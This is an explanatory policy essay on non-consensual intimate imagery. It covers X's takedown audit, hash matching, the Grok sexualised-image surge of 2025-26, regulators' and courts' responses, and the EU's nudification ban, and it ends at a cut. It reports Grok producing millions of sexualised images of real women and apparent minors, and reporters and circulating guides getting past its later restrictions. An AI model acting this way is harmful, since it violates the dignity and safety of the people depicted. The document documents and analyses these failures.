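*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, tested whether X would remove fake nudes if someone reported them. The researchers generated five nude images of women who did not exist and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. Posing as the women in the images, they reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. The reports contained nearly the same short message, except that the copyright reports included the legal statements X required.

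X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, and took 20 hours on average. During the three weeks that the researchers watched, it removed none of the 25 posts reported as non-consensual nudity. It temporarily suspended the five accounts whose posts were reported for copyright infringement and took no action against the other five.

The result is less precise than a comparison of 25 posts with 25 others suggests. X removed all the copies of a given image within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals were closer to five separate decisions. The posts had about eight views each, so the test can't show how X treated images that were spreading. But chance is unlikely to explain such a complete split, and X's rules at the time prohibited sexual deepfakes. In Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, Li concludes that legal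 pressure works and platform goodwill doesn't.

That is a good argument for having a law, though it doesn't show that this one will work as well as copyright law does. A platform that ignores an intimate-image request faces enforcement only by the FTC, which receives complaints about many platforms and chooses which to pursue.

The copyright route was never a good substitute, since a woman whose face appears in a generated picture may own no copyright in it. X's copyright form also required a street address, and X passed the complainant's details to the person who had posted the image. (Its nudity form asked for official identification instead.)

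The Act gives victims a clearer way to get images removed, but they still have to find and report each one. Harlan, Jo and Crockett, in a 2026 white paper hosted by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, compared the reporting systems of seven major platforms and found them burdensome and opaque. Most of the platforms did not clearly explain what they had removed or what happened to the perpetrator. The dominant ones tended to leave a reported image visible while they checked the report. Harlan and colleagues want platforms to hide the image before verifying the report. They also call for standard reporting categories and better updates on each case.

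The FTC addresses some of this in its guidance to businesses. It asks platforms to give each request a tracking number, accept requests from people without accounts, and tell requesters whether the image has been removed and, if not, why. Li objects that survivors must still search for images of their own abuse, document them, and start again when an image appears on another site.

### Finding copies of an image

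Before the main test, Li and colleagues found that when the same picture appeared in two posts, X removed only the reported post, even when both were on the same account. The Act's rule on known identical copies deals with this failure. Platforms usually find such copies by hash matching.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of digits. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark, so similar pictures get similar strings. Suppose a perceptual hash has 64 binary digits and a platform treats two pictures as a match if they differ in at most 8. A resized copy might differ in 3 and match, while a heavily cropped one might differ in 20 and be missed. The platform could raise the limit to 20, but it would then block unrelated pictures too.

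A new picture of the same woman in a different pose and room would differ from the first in about 32 digits, as two unrelated pictures would. The software compares patterns and doesn't identify the people in them. Two fakes made from the same photograph might be similar enough to match, but then the filter might also block the original, fully clothed photograph.

StopNCII, a service for adults, extends hash matching across companies. A person's device computes the hash, so the image never has to leave it. Participating platforms then compare uploads with a shared list of hashes, which can stop a known picture before anyone sees it on those platforms. The service can't help someone who doesn't yet know that a fake exists, and Li and colleagues warn that people can edit a picture to avoid a match.

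The Act does not require platforms to join such a list or to block later uploads. The FTC only recommends that they consider hashing removed images and sharing the hashes with StopNCII, or with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images of minors. Britain is moving toward prevention. Its regulator, Ofcom, proposed hash matching for intimate images in 2025, and in September 2026 warned companies that they had only a few weeks to introduce protections against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes. To catch an image that hasn't been hashed, a platform needs software that recognises nudity or signs of AI generation, but neither shows whether the person consented.

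### False requests and the cost of delay

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". People already send false copyright notices to suppress material they dislike, and the Act gives them a faster procedure with fewer risks. For example, someone could falsely claim to represent an adult performer and ask a platform to remove videos she published herself. The Act would give her no right to object, or even to learn why the platform removed them.

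The audit of X also supports this worry. X accepted all 25 copyright claims in about a day, although the complainants did not exist and the researchers had picked their addresses at random. When a platform acts this quickly, impostors may get images removed as fast as real victims do.

The financial incentives also favour removal. Suppose, as in the copyright example, that wrongly removing a post costs a platform $50 in lost business. If refusing a valid request always led to the full penalty of $53,088, removal would be cheaper whenever the request had more than about a 0.09% chance of being valid. If the FTC penalised only one in 100 of these refusals, the threshold would rise to about 9%. Weak enforcement gives lawful images some protection, but only because it also makes ignoring real victims cheaper.

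The Act leaves platforms some room for judgment. They have to act only on valid requests, and in its guidance the FTC expects them to refuse some. The Act gives them immunity from claims over a good-faith removal only if the facts made it "apparent" that publication was unlawful. A platform that deleted a picture of a fully clothed politician could hardly claim this immunity. Whether it applies is much harder to judge for intimate images, because their lawfulness depends on consent.

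Supporters of fast removal reply that delay harms victims most. Li and colleagues cite research finding that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours and that popular hashtags fade after 17 hours. On those figures, a platform that uses the full 48 hours will often remove an image after most of its audience has seen it. A wrongful removal is also easier to reverse, because a platform can restore a video a week later but can't make viewers forget a fake nude.

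This is a strong argument against long checks before removal, but a much weaker one against a counter-notice, which comes after the image is down. Copying the counter-notice in copyright law would be a mistake, because the image would go back up after 10 to 14 business days unless the victim went to court, and an abuser could lie in a counter-notice as easily as in a removal request. Congress could instead let uploaders submit evidence of consent, without giving them the victim's address, and have a person review it while the image stays hidden. It could also penalise people who knowingly file false removal requests. This wouldn't delay removals, but the warning on the form would need careful wording because legal threats frighten honest people too.

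## Grok's sexualised images on X, December 2025 to late 2026

Over nine days around New Year 2026, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, and at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. xAI, which makes Grok and owned X, restricted the image feature in two steps by mid-January, but the restrictions mostly covered X. Reporters were still getting sexualised pictures of people from the chatbot in February, and found dozens of sexual deepfakes on its website in June. British and EU regulators opened investigations in January that were still running in the autumn.

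### How it began

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that let users generate adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. On X, anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's public account and ask for different clothes, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread. Such requests grew more common during December, and late in the month Musk announced a feature that let X users edit posted images with one click.

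On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. The chatbot had written the apology, so it hardly committed the company to anything, and users kept requesting sexualised images. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), dates the surge in interest from that day. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted fourteen times as many in the next nine.

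Most of the requests concerned other people's pictures or posts. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and found that 95% were replies to someone else. About 83% of the people asking appeared to be male. Plain requests worked, so they didn't need to trick the system. For a rough sense of scale, the deepfake forum MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

On 6 January, X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the company its highest engagement ever. He didn't mention the images, and nobody outside X can say how much of the traffic was due to them. Still, the company had a commercial reason to delay switching the feature off.

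### Why the estimates differ

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, gives the highest estimate, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. The campaign group extrapolated this from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X from 29 December to 8 January. Its software classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised.

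The group reports an F1 score of 95% for the software. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the software finds. With that score, the true total could be between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, depending on whether the software flagged too many images or too few. Random sampling error adds only about 30,000 either way.

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, the other classified those images as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. They found that "at least 41 percent" of the images were sexual images of women, and the newspaper applied that share to all 4.4 million images from the nine days.

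| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 of 4.6 million | 525,000 of 4.4 million | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in "minimal attire" |
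| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

The difference in dates explains very little of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million. If 65% of the newspaper's 4.4 million images were sexualised, the total would still be nearly 2.9 million. The lower figure also leaves out men, which explains more of the gap. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, and 81% of 2.9 million is about 2.3 million. The newspaper probably also used a stricter test of what is sexual, which would account for the last half a million or so. It called its figure conservative, while the campaign group counted anyone in swimwear.

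The AI Forensics sample mostly predates the surge. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) first published the figures on 5 January, when users were still making large numbers of requests. About half the images in the sample already showed people in minimal attire, which suggests that the one-click feature and Musk's post mainly increased the number of images and had less effect on what people asked for.

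Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites two figures far below 190 a minute. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. The detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December, counting only the stream of images it was observing. Each figure covers a single day, and neither was an estimate of everything Grok posted.

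Reviewers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate confirmed by hand that 101 of the sampled images were sexualised and showed someone clearly under 18. That scales up to about 23,000 such images overall, or between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 allowing for sampling error. AI Forensics reported 2%, four times the Center's share, because it counted every image of a person who looked under 18, however they were dressed.

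Neither the 3 million nor the 23,000 is a count of illegal images. The campaign group did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether the people shown had consented or even existed, or whether the photographs were already sexualised. Later reports left out these caveats. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, calls all 3 million non-consensual. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images, although the estimate includes children in swimwear and the legal definition of CSAM varies by country. Many of the 3 million were surely non-consensual, given how many requests were replies to strangers, but none of the three studies shows how many were illegal.

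### What each response changed

In his first public response, on 3 January, Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. India's technology ministry demanded that X remove unlawful images and punish the users responsible. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it also ordered the company to review Grok's technology and governance, fix any shortcomings and report back. The review was the only demand that could lead to a change in what Grok produced.

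X's removals were incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended. Extrapolated to all of X, that is roughly 4,000 to 9,000 images. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open the image. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch says in *Sexualized images on X* that it reported one post as non-consensual sexualisation and was told the post did not break X's rules. It also says X has actively blocked its attempts to find such material.

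On 8 January according to the newspaper, or 9 January according to most other reports, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, but didn't change what Grok would make for them. The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for that status, had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on exactly as before, they would have made about 108,000 images a day, of which 44,000 to 70,000 would have been sexualised, based on the shares in the table.

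The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* accepts that subscriptions can help prevent abuse because paying users are easier to trace, as long as the operator adds proper safeguards and doesn't simply charge for the abuse. But Grok's own website was still open to free users at the time and didn't ask for a login, bank card or proof of age.

On 14 January X went further, saying that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis for any user, including subscribers. This was the first measure aimed at what the system would produce. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from 53% to below 10%. However, AI Forensics measured the lower figure on 13 and 14 January, so either X had introduced some of the safeguards before announcing them or subscribers were asking for different things. The timing makes it hard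 to attribute the fall to any one measure. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes both bans as temporary. A national block stops all lawful uses of the chatbot in that country. Geoblocking allows lawful uses, because the company refuses certain requests only where the law forbids them. Neither measure stops users in other countries from generating the images, which was Just Security's objection to geoblocking.

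Apple and Google could have removed Grok from their app stores in every country at once. Their rules prohibit "nudifying" apps, and they had removed such apps by other developers. Twenty-eight women's groups and other advocacy organisations published an open letter asking them to act on X and Grok. By 22 January neither company had removed Grok from its store or answered Engadget's questions.

### What people could still get from Grok

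Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports the most systematic of the later tests. After X announced the new limits, nine reporters gave Grok prompts framed as realistic cases of abuse. According to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had said that the person shown was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, Grok produced them for 29 of 43 prompts, including some in which the reporters said that the person had not consented.

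Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts a difference of this size would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The percentages also do not measure how often Grok complied with ordinary users, since the reporters chose prompts to test its limits. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the identical prompts, so refusing them was clearly technically feasible.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the same investigation, reports that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing images in such numbers. The fix had worked best there, where outsiders could see the results. On the website and app, AI Forensics had found material far more explicit than anything on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. In the second half of January it was still finding images of people who might be minors, which it passed to French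 regulators and to a French organisation that handles reports of CSAM.

In June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of one American politician, still accessible on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting round the January restrictions were circulating openly. WIRED also tried problematic prompts on other systems. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them all, while Google's Gemini refused one and produced an image for another.

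In September 2026, The New York Times reported a finding by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). The newspaper's own experiment found users still sharing CSAM on X, including material that authorities had already flagged, which hash matching is meant to catch.

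### What regulators could reach

Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users share material with one another. Other users can see the pictures that Grok's account posts in threads on X, so the Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal images, take proportionate steps to prevent them, and remove them swiftly once it knows of them.

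Most of those duties don't apply if the standalone chatbot shows the same picture only to the person who asked for it. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that when a chatbot creates an image without searching the web, the Act generally covers the image only if other users can see it or if it is pornographic. For pornographic images, the provider's duty is to use age checks to keep children out. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate standalone Grok's creation of illegal images, and was considering only whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

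Three days later it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. A person who privately asked the Grok app for such a picture could then be prosecuted, but the online safety regulator still had no power over the app's creation of the picture.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, has a wider reach in this respect. That law applies to what a company does with someone's photograph, so it matters less whether the result appears in public. On the day of Ofcom's statement, the ICO opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It is examining Grok's development and deployment, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

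In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, sets aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content. The dropped part concerned pornography that some account holders could open without proving their age. It had little to do with Grok, and X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. At that point Ofcom had made no finding on the illegal images and planned another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

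Ofcom said in February that any wider powers were a matter for government and Parliament, and that ministers would look at how to regulate chatbots. Its October update still dealt only with X. Extending the Act to private chatbots would close the gap for future pictures, but the new duties would probably not apply to those Grok made before they took effect.

The European Commission's case depends on what X did before it launched the feature. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks that their services create. On 26 January 2026, the Commission announced that it would examine whether X had done this for Grok, and whether X had sent it a special risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical effect on X's risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A breach of either duty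 can be proved without identifying individual pictures, so this part of the DSA suits a generator much better than its notice procedure does.

Vergnolle read all three of X's annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X did acknowledge generative AI as a significant source of risk, but without naming Grok.

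AI Forensics and Vergnolle also differ about how far the DSA extends. AI Forensics says that it does not currently cover Grok's website and mobile apps, so the company can move a harmful ability there as pressure on X increases. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" that X should have assessed. The Commission could settle this by defining "related system". A narrow definition would let a platform leave its riskiest tool out of its risk report by offering it through a separate app, while a very broad one would extend the rules for large platforms to chatbots in general, which the DSA's drafters probably did not intend.

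The Commission had not decided the Grok case by 3 December, when it announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) suggests what a decision on Grok might contain. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had assessed the risk inadequately and taken weak measures against it, and it proposed specific changes such as verifying advertisers. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But the Commission had opened the Meta proceedings in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028.

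Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed new rules when it was enforcing the existing ones so slowly. The EU's ban on nudification tools began to apply the same week. Slow enforcement is a real problem, and the new ban will need enforcing too. But if the DSA covers Grok only within X, even the most vigorous enforcement wouldn't reach the standalone app. Europe had one other way to act on the app. xAI had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code for general-purpose AI models, which commits it to identifying risks from CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, and AI Forensics argues that the EU's AI Office could investigate on that basis.

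### Who caused the harm?

Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Musk had already said in January that users were responsible for such images, and xAI's terms of service also make users responsible for what they generate. On this view, Grok is a tool, and the person who misuses it causes the harm.

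Virginia and Oregon took the opposite view on 23 November, blaming the design in the first lawsuits by American states over the images. "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Virginia alleges in its complaint, according to OPB. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety. The main defendant is SpaceX, which now includes X, xAI and Grok, so the division between platform and generator that hampers regulators matters less here.

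*Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that both states rely on consumer protection law and that Virginia seeks up to $2,500 per violation. The total could be small or enormous, depending on what a court counts as one violation. Consumer protection law has an advantage for the states, because a claim that the company falsely told consumers it was protecting them could succeed even if a court held the users responsible for every picture.

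A group of women shown in the images has also brought a proposed class action in California over the sexual deepfakes. xAI asked the court to make them reveal their names, but the judge refused, finding their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI also failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

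A survivor of child sexual abuse makes the more serious allegation that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, reports that Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. Vergnolle also mentions an accusation that xAI trained the model on CSAM. No court has ruled on these claims. If the training allegation is true, filters on prompts and outputs would be an inadequate fix, because the material would have helped shape the model itself.

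Both answers can be true. A person who asks for a sexual picture of a child is to blame for asking, whether or not the software produces it. But the evidence from January suggests that the company shares responsibility. Other companies' systems refused prompts that Grok accepted. The share of revealing images on X also fell by more than four-fifths in about two weeks, and so many users are unlikely to have lost interest that quickly. The paywall, which changed who could ask, may explain some of the fall, but it was also the company's decision.

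Vergnolle notes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

The suits would also lead to different remedies. If xAI wins against its user, only that man would have to pay or stop, and Grok would work as before. The states are asking for new consumer protections as well as money, so a win for them could force changes to Grok. A court would then have to decide what Grok must refuse and how to check that it does.

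## Laws that ban a generating ability: the EU's AI Act amendment and Minnesota's nudification law

In the second half of 2026, the European Union and Minnesota began applying laws against supplying AI tools that make fake nudes of real people. A company can break either law before anyone has reported an image. The EU's ban applies to a general-purpose tool only if the company behind it took too few precautions against such images, or failed to correct misuse that it saw or that people reported. Minnesota's law, at least as xAI describes it, makes the company liable whenever a user manages to make such an image, however good the company's filters are. A federal appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold in October while xAI argues that it is unconstitutional.

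### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI products, bans a short list of practices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, which have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Point (ba) bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The consent must cover that particular generation, so a woman who once posed nude has not agreed to a fake. Point (bb) bans the same acts for systems that generate CSAM, except where national law provides a defence, such as for police investigating a crime.

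The European Parliament and Council narrowed point (ba) in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They defined intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts or nipples. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, clothing try-on apps that expose nothing, or most pictures of people in bikinis. It would therefore have missed many of the images Grok posted on X, though not the full nudity on Grok's website. Paragraph 1b also allows people to edit an existing intimate image, for example by changing the background, if they don't increase the exposure or alter the sexual activity.

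Paragraph 1a sets out when a provider, the company that supplies the system, breaks the ban. A regulator would have to answer four questions.

1. Is making such material the system's intended purpose?
2. If not, do its design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"?
3. Can users get that outcome without significant technical modification?
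4. Does the system lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct observed or reported misuse?

The ban applies if the intended purpose is to make such material. Otherwise it applies only if the answers to all three remaining questions are yes.

"Capability ban" is a slightly misleading name, because the recitals state that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A company may train a model that can generate nude images of anyone, as long as it doesn't release a system without adequate safeguards. Just Security wanted regulators to govern capabilities at the model level, but the EU has mostly regulated the system.

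Whether deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system, break the ban depends only on their own purpose. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator breaks no rule, even if it gets a nude by accident. The AI Act doesn't count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so the ban on use hardly affects someone who privately makes fake nudes of a classmate. That remains a matter for criminal law, which the amendment leaves in place.

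### How a report becomes a duty to repair

The words "observed or reported misuse" mean that a report can require a provider to change its system, rather than only delete content as a takedown notice would. Suppose someone tells a provider that its chatbot will undress people in photographs if the user describes the request as a medical exercise. Deleting the pictures would leave the method working, so the provider would have to change its filter, its training or another part of the system. The recitals call for corrective measures when people get around the safeguards, which suggests that the provider has to fix them even if it argues that banning the user corrected the misuse.

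The report is also evidence, because a provider that has received a working prompt and tried it can hardly claim that the outcome was unforeseeable or that nobody could reproduce it. The most useful report therefore gives a method that someone else can repeat, the version of the system, and the results. A web address adds little, although it is essential to a takedown notice.

A false report does less damage here than a false takedown notice, because the provider can usually test the claim before changing anything. Testing for CSAM is harder, since producing the material may be a crime. The recitals of the EU amendment list testing a system's compliance with the ban among the activities that a defence under national law can cover. According to Riana Pfefferkorn, this is more than American law offers testers. But a recital can't create a defence by itself, so the protection depends on each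 country's law.

Article 5 contains almost none of the procedure that usually accompanies a takedown notice. It doesn't specify who may report misuse, what a report must contain or how quickly the provider has to respond. The recitals mention "notice and action mechanisms", but only as one of several safeguards a provider could adopt. The AI Act also doesn't clearly state that the duty to correct reported misuse continues after release. It defines placing a system on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, but most reports arrive later. Since nobody can correct reported misuse before release, lawmakers must have meant the duty to continue.

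### Three invented systems

An app that turns photographs of clothed people into nudes is designed to make intimate images, so its provider can't defend it by pointing to filters. It could be lawful only if the people depicted had consented, and under the recitals, the provider should have reliable means of collecting and demonstrating that consent. Having the customer tick a box that says "I have permission" would surely not be enough, but an identity check might be if the app were for adult performers to use on their own photographs. If the provider relabelled the nudifying app as a fashion tool without changing how it worked, the ban would probably still apply, because nudes would be a foreseeable result and the app would have no safeguards against them.

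A general chatbot with imperfect filters is a harder case. Suppose its filters fail on average once in 1,000 independent attempts to make a fake nude. Someone who tries 1,000 times then has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That success is foreseeable, but it is doubtful whether an occasional chance result counts as "reproducible". If a user finds a wording that works nine times in ten and posts it on a forum, the average failure rate may barely change at first, but anyone can now reproduce the result.

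A provider that blocks that wording within days of a report has a good argument that its safeguards are adequate, but if it leaves the wording working for months, it probably breaks the ban, even though the model has not changed. Competitors' products would also matter, because the recitals compare safeguards with the state of the art. In January, systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts that Grok accepted, which would have been strong evidence against xAI if the ban had applied then.

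The third system is an open-weight image model, which anyone can download and alter. Its developer trains it without pornography and adds a filter. A hobbyist then trains a copy on sexual images and publishes it as a tool for undressing people in photos. The hobbyist's version fails the test because of its purpose alone. The developer has probably not broken the ban, because retraining a model on new images looks like a significant technical modification.

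The developer's position would be weaker if the filter were a separate program that anyone could switch off by deleting one line of code. Article 5 doesn't define "significant", and deleting a line is a trivial change with a large effect. Correcting reported misuse is also difficult, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded. According to the recitals, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. This might mean fixing the next version, which would leave existing copies unchanged.

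### What counts as adequate

The legality of a general-purpose system depends on the words "reasonable and adequate", which the amendment's articles don't define. The recitals say that safeguards must align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. But nobody has said what failure rate is sufficient or who has to demonstrate that the safeguards work, so a company can adopt every safeguard on the list and still not know whether its system is lawful.

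The ban began before the guidelines were final. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission's consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027.

The lawmakers answer the charge of vagueness implicitly, when they defend the ban as proportionate. They accept in the recitals that it interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but justify this partly on the grounds that providers of general-purpose systems need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. A fixed numerical limit would be more predictable, but it would soon be out of date, and a limit that suits a chatbot could be impossible for an open model to meet. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable in a rule that covers such different products, but the guidelines could reduce it a good deal by describing a standard test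 and the results regulators expect.

While lawmakers were still negotiating the amendment, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) set out the views of AlgorithmWatch, the non-profit that had tried to report images on X. AlgorithmWatch supported a ban but argued that providers should not be liable for every conceivable use, because nobody can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard. If a third party strips the safeguards from a model and builds an application on it, AlgorithmWatch wants the third party to be liable, not the original developer. The final text is similar, but it protects the original developer only if getting around the safeguards requires significant modification.

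They also wanted two things that lawmakers left out. Users would have a guaranteed way to report weaknesses to providers, and editing tools would need the consent of any real person shown, with exceptions for art and satire. The reporting channel would have been valuable, because a duty to correct reported misuse achieves little if the provider can make itself hard to reach. The consent rule would have been far too broad, since it would apparently have required a stranger's permission to remove them from the background of a holiday photograph.

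Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to go beyond the new ban and cover the misuse of open-weight models and sites with "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Manipulated images of only eight were still online, but the researchers found gateway pages for 22. A gateway page contains no fake picture to take down, and its owner may not supply an AI system, so the new ban may miss it. Their proposal need not conflict with AlgorithmWatch's position, as long as liability for misuse falls on the person who alters or misuses the model.

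### Who enforces the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The 7% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act as passed in 2024 applies the lower figure instead. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would then risk a fine of at most €140,000. An order to withdraw the tool from the market would probably worry the site's owner more than the fine.

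The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for enforcement when a system's provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It is also responsible for systems built into the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the DSA. Grok inside X falls into both categories. The standalone Grok app should fall into the first, so the AI Office can act on it even if AI Forensics is right that the DSA doesn't cover the app.

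National market surveillance authorities are responsible for most other systems, including nudification sites that run on someone else's model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the enforcement of Article 5 as "highly fragmented and decentralized". Some countries may have no authority ready to act. Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, citing delays in setting up national authorities as one reason, but they did not postpone the ban.

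The AI Office can demand access to the systems it supervises and explanations of how they work, inspect a company's premises, and order the company to comply within a set period. The company then has to describe what it has done. This description doesn't prove that a repair works, but the office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. It can also make a company's promises binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information.

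Outsiders can complain to the authorities, which may lead the AI Office to open an investigation. The office must reply within four months if a national authority asks it to look into a system, but the amendment's article on the office's powers sets no such deadline for complaints from the public. A woman who reports a working method for undressing people in photos could therefore wait indefinitely to hear whether anyone is examining it.

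On 3 December, the day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but sites of this kind were unlikely to close voluntarily. Shultz and colleagues observe that most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside the EU, and propose duties for the companies these sites rely on, including hosts, payment providers and app stores. Britain has instead created criminal offences covering nudification tools, and in October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on them.

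### Minnesota's stricter rule

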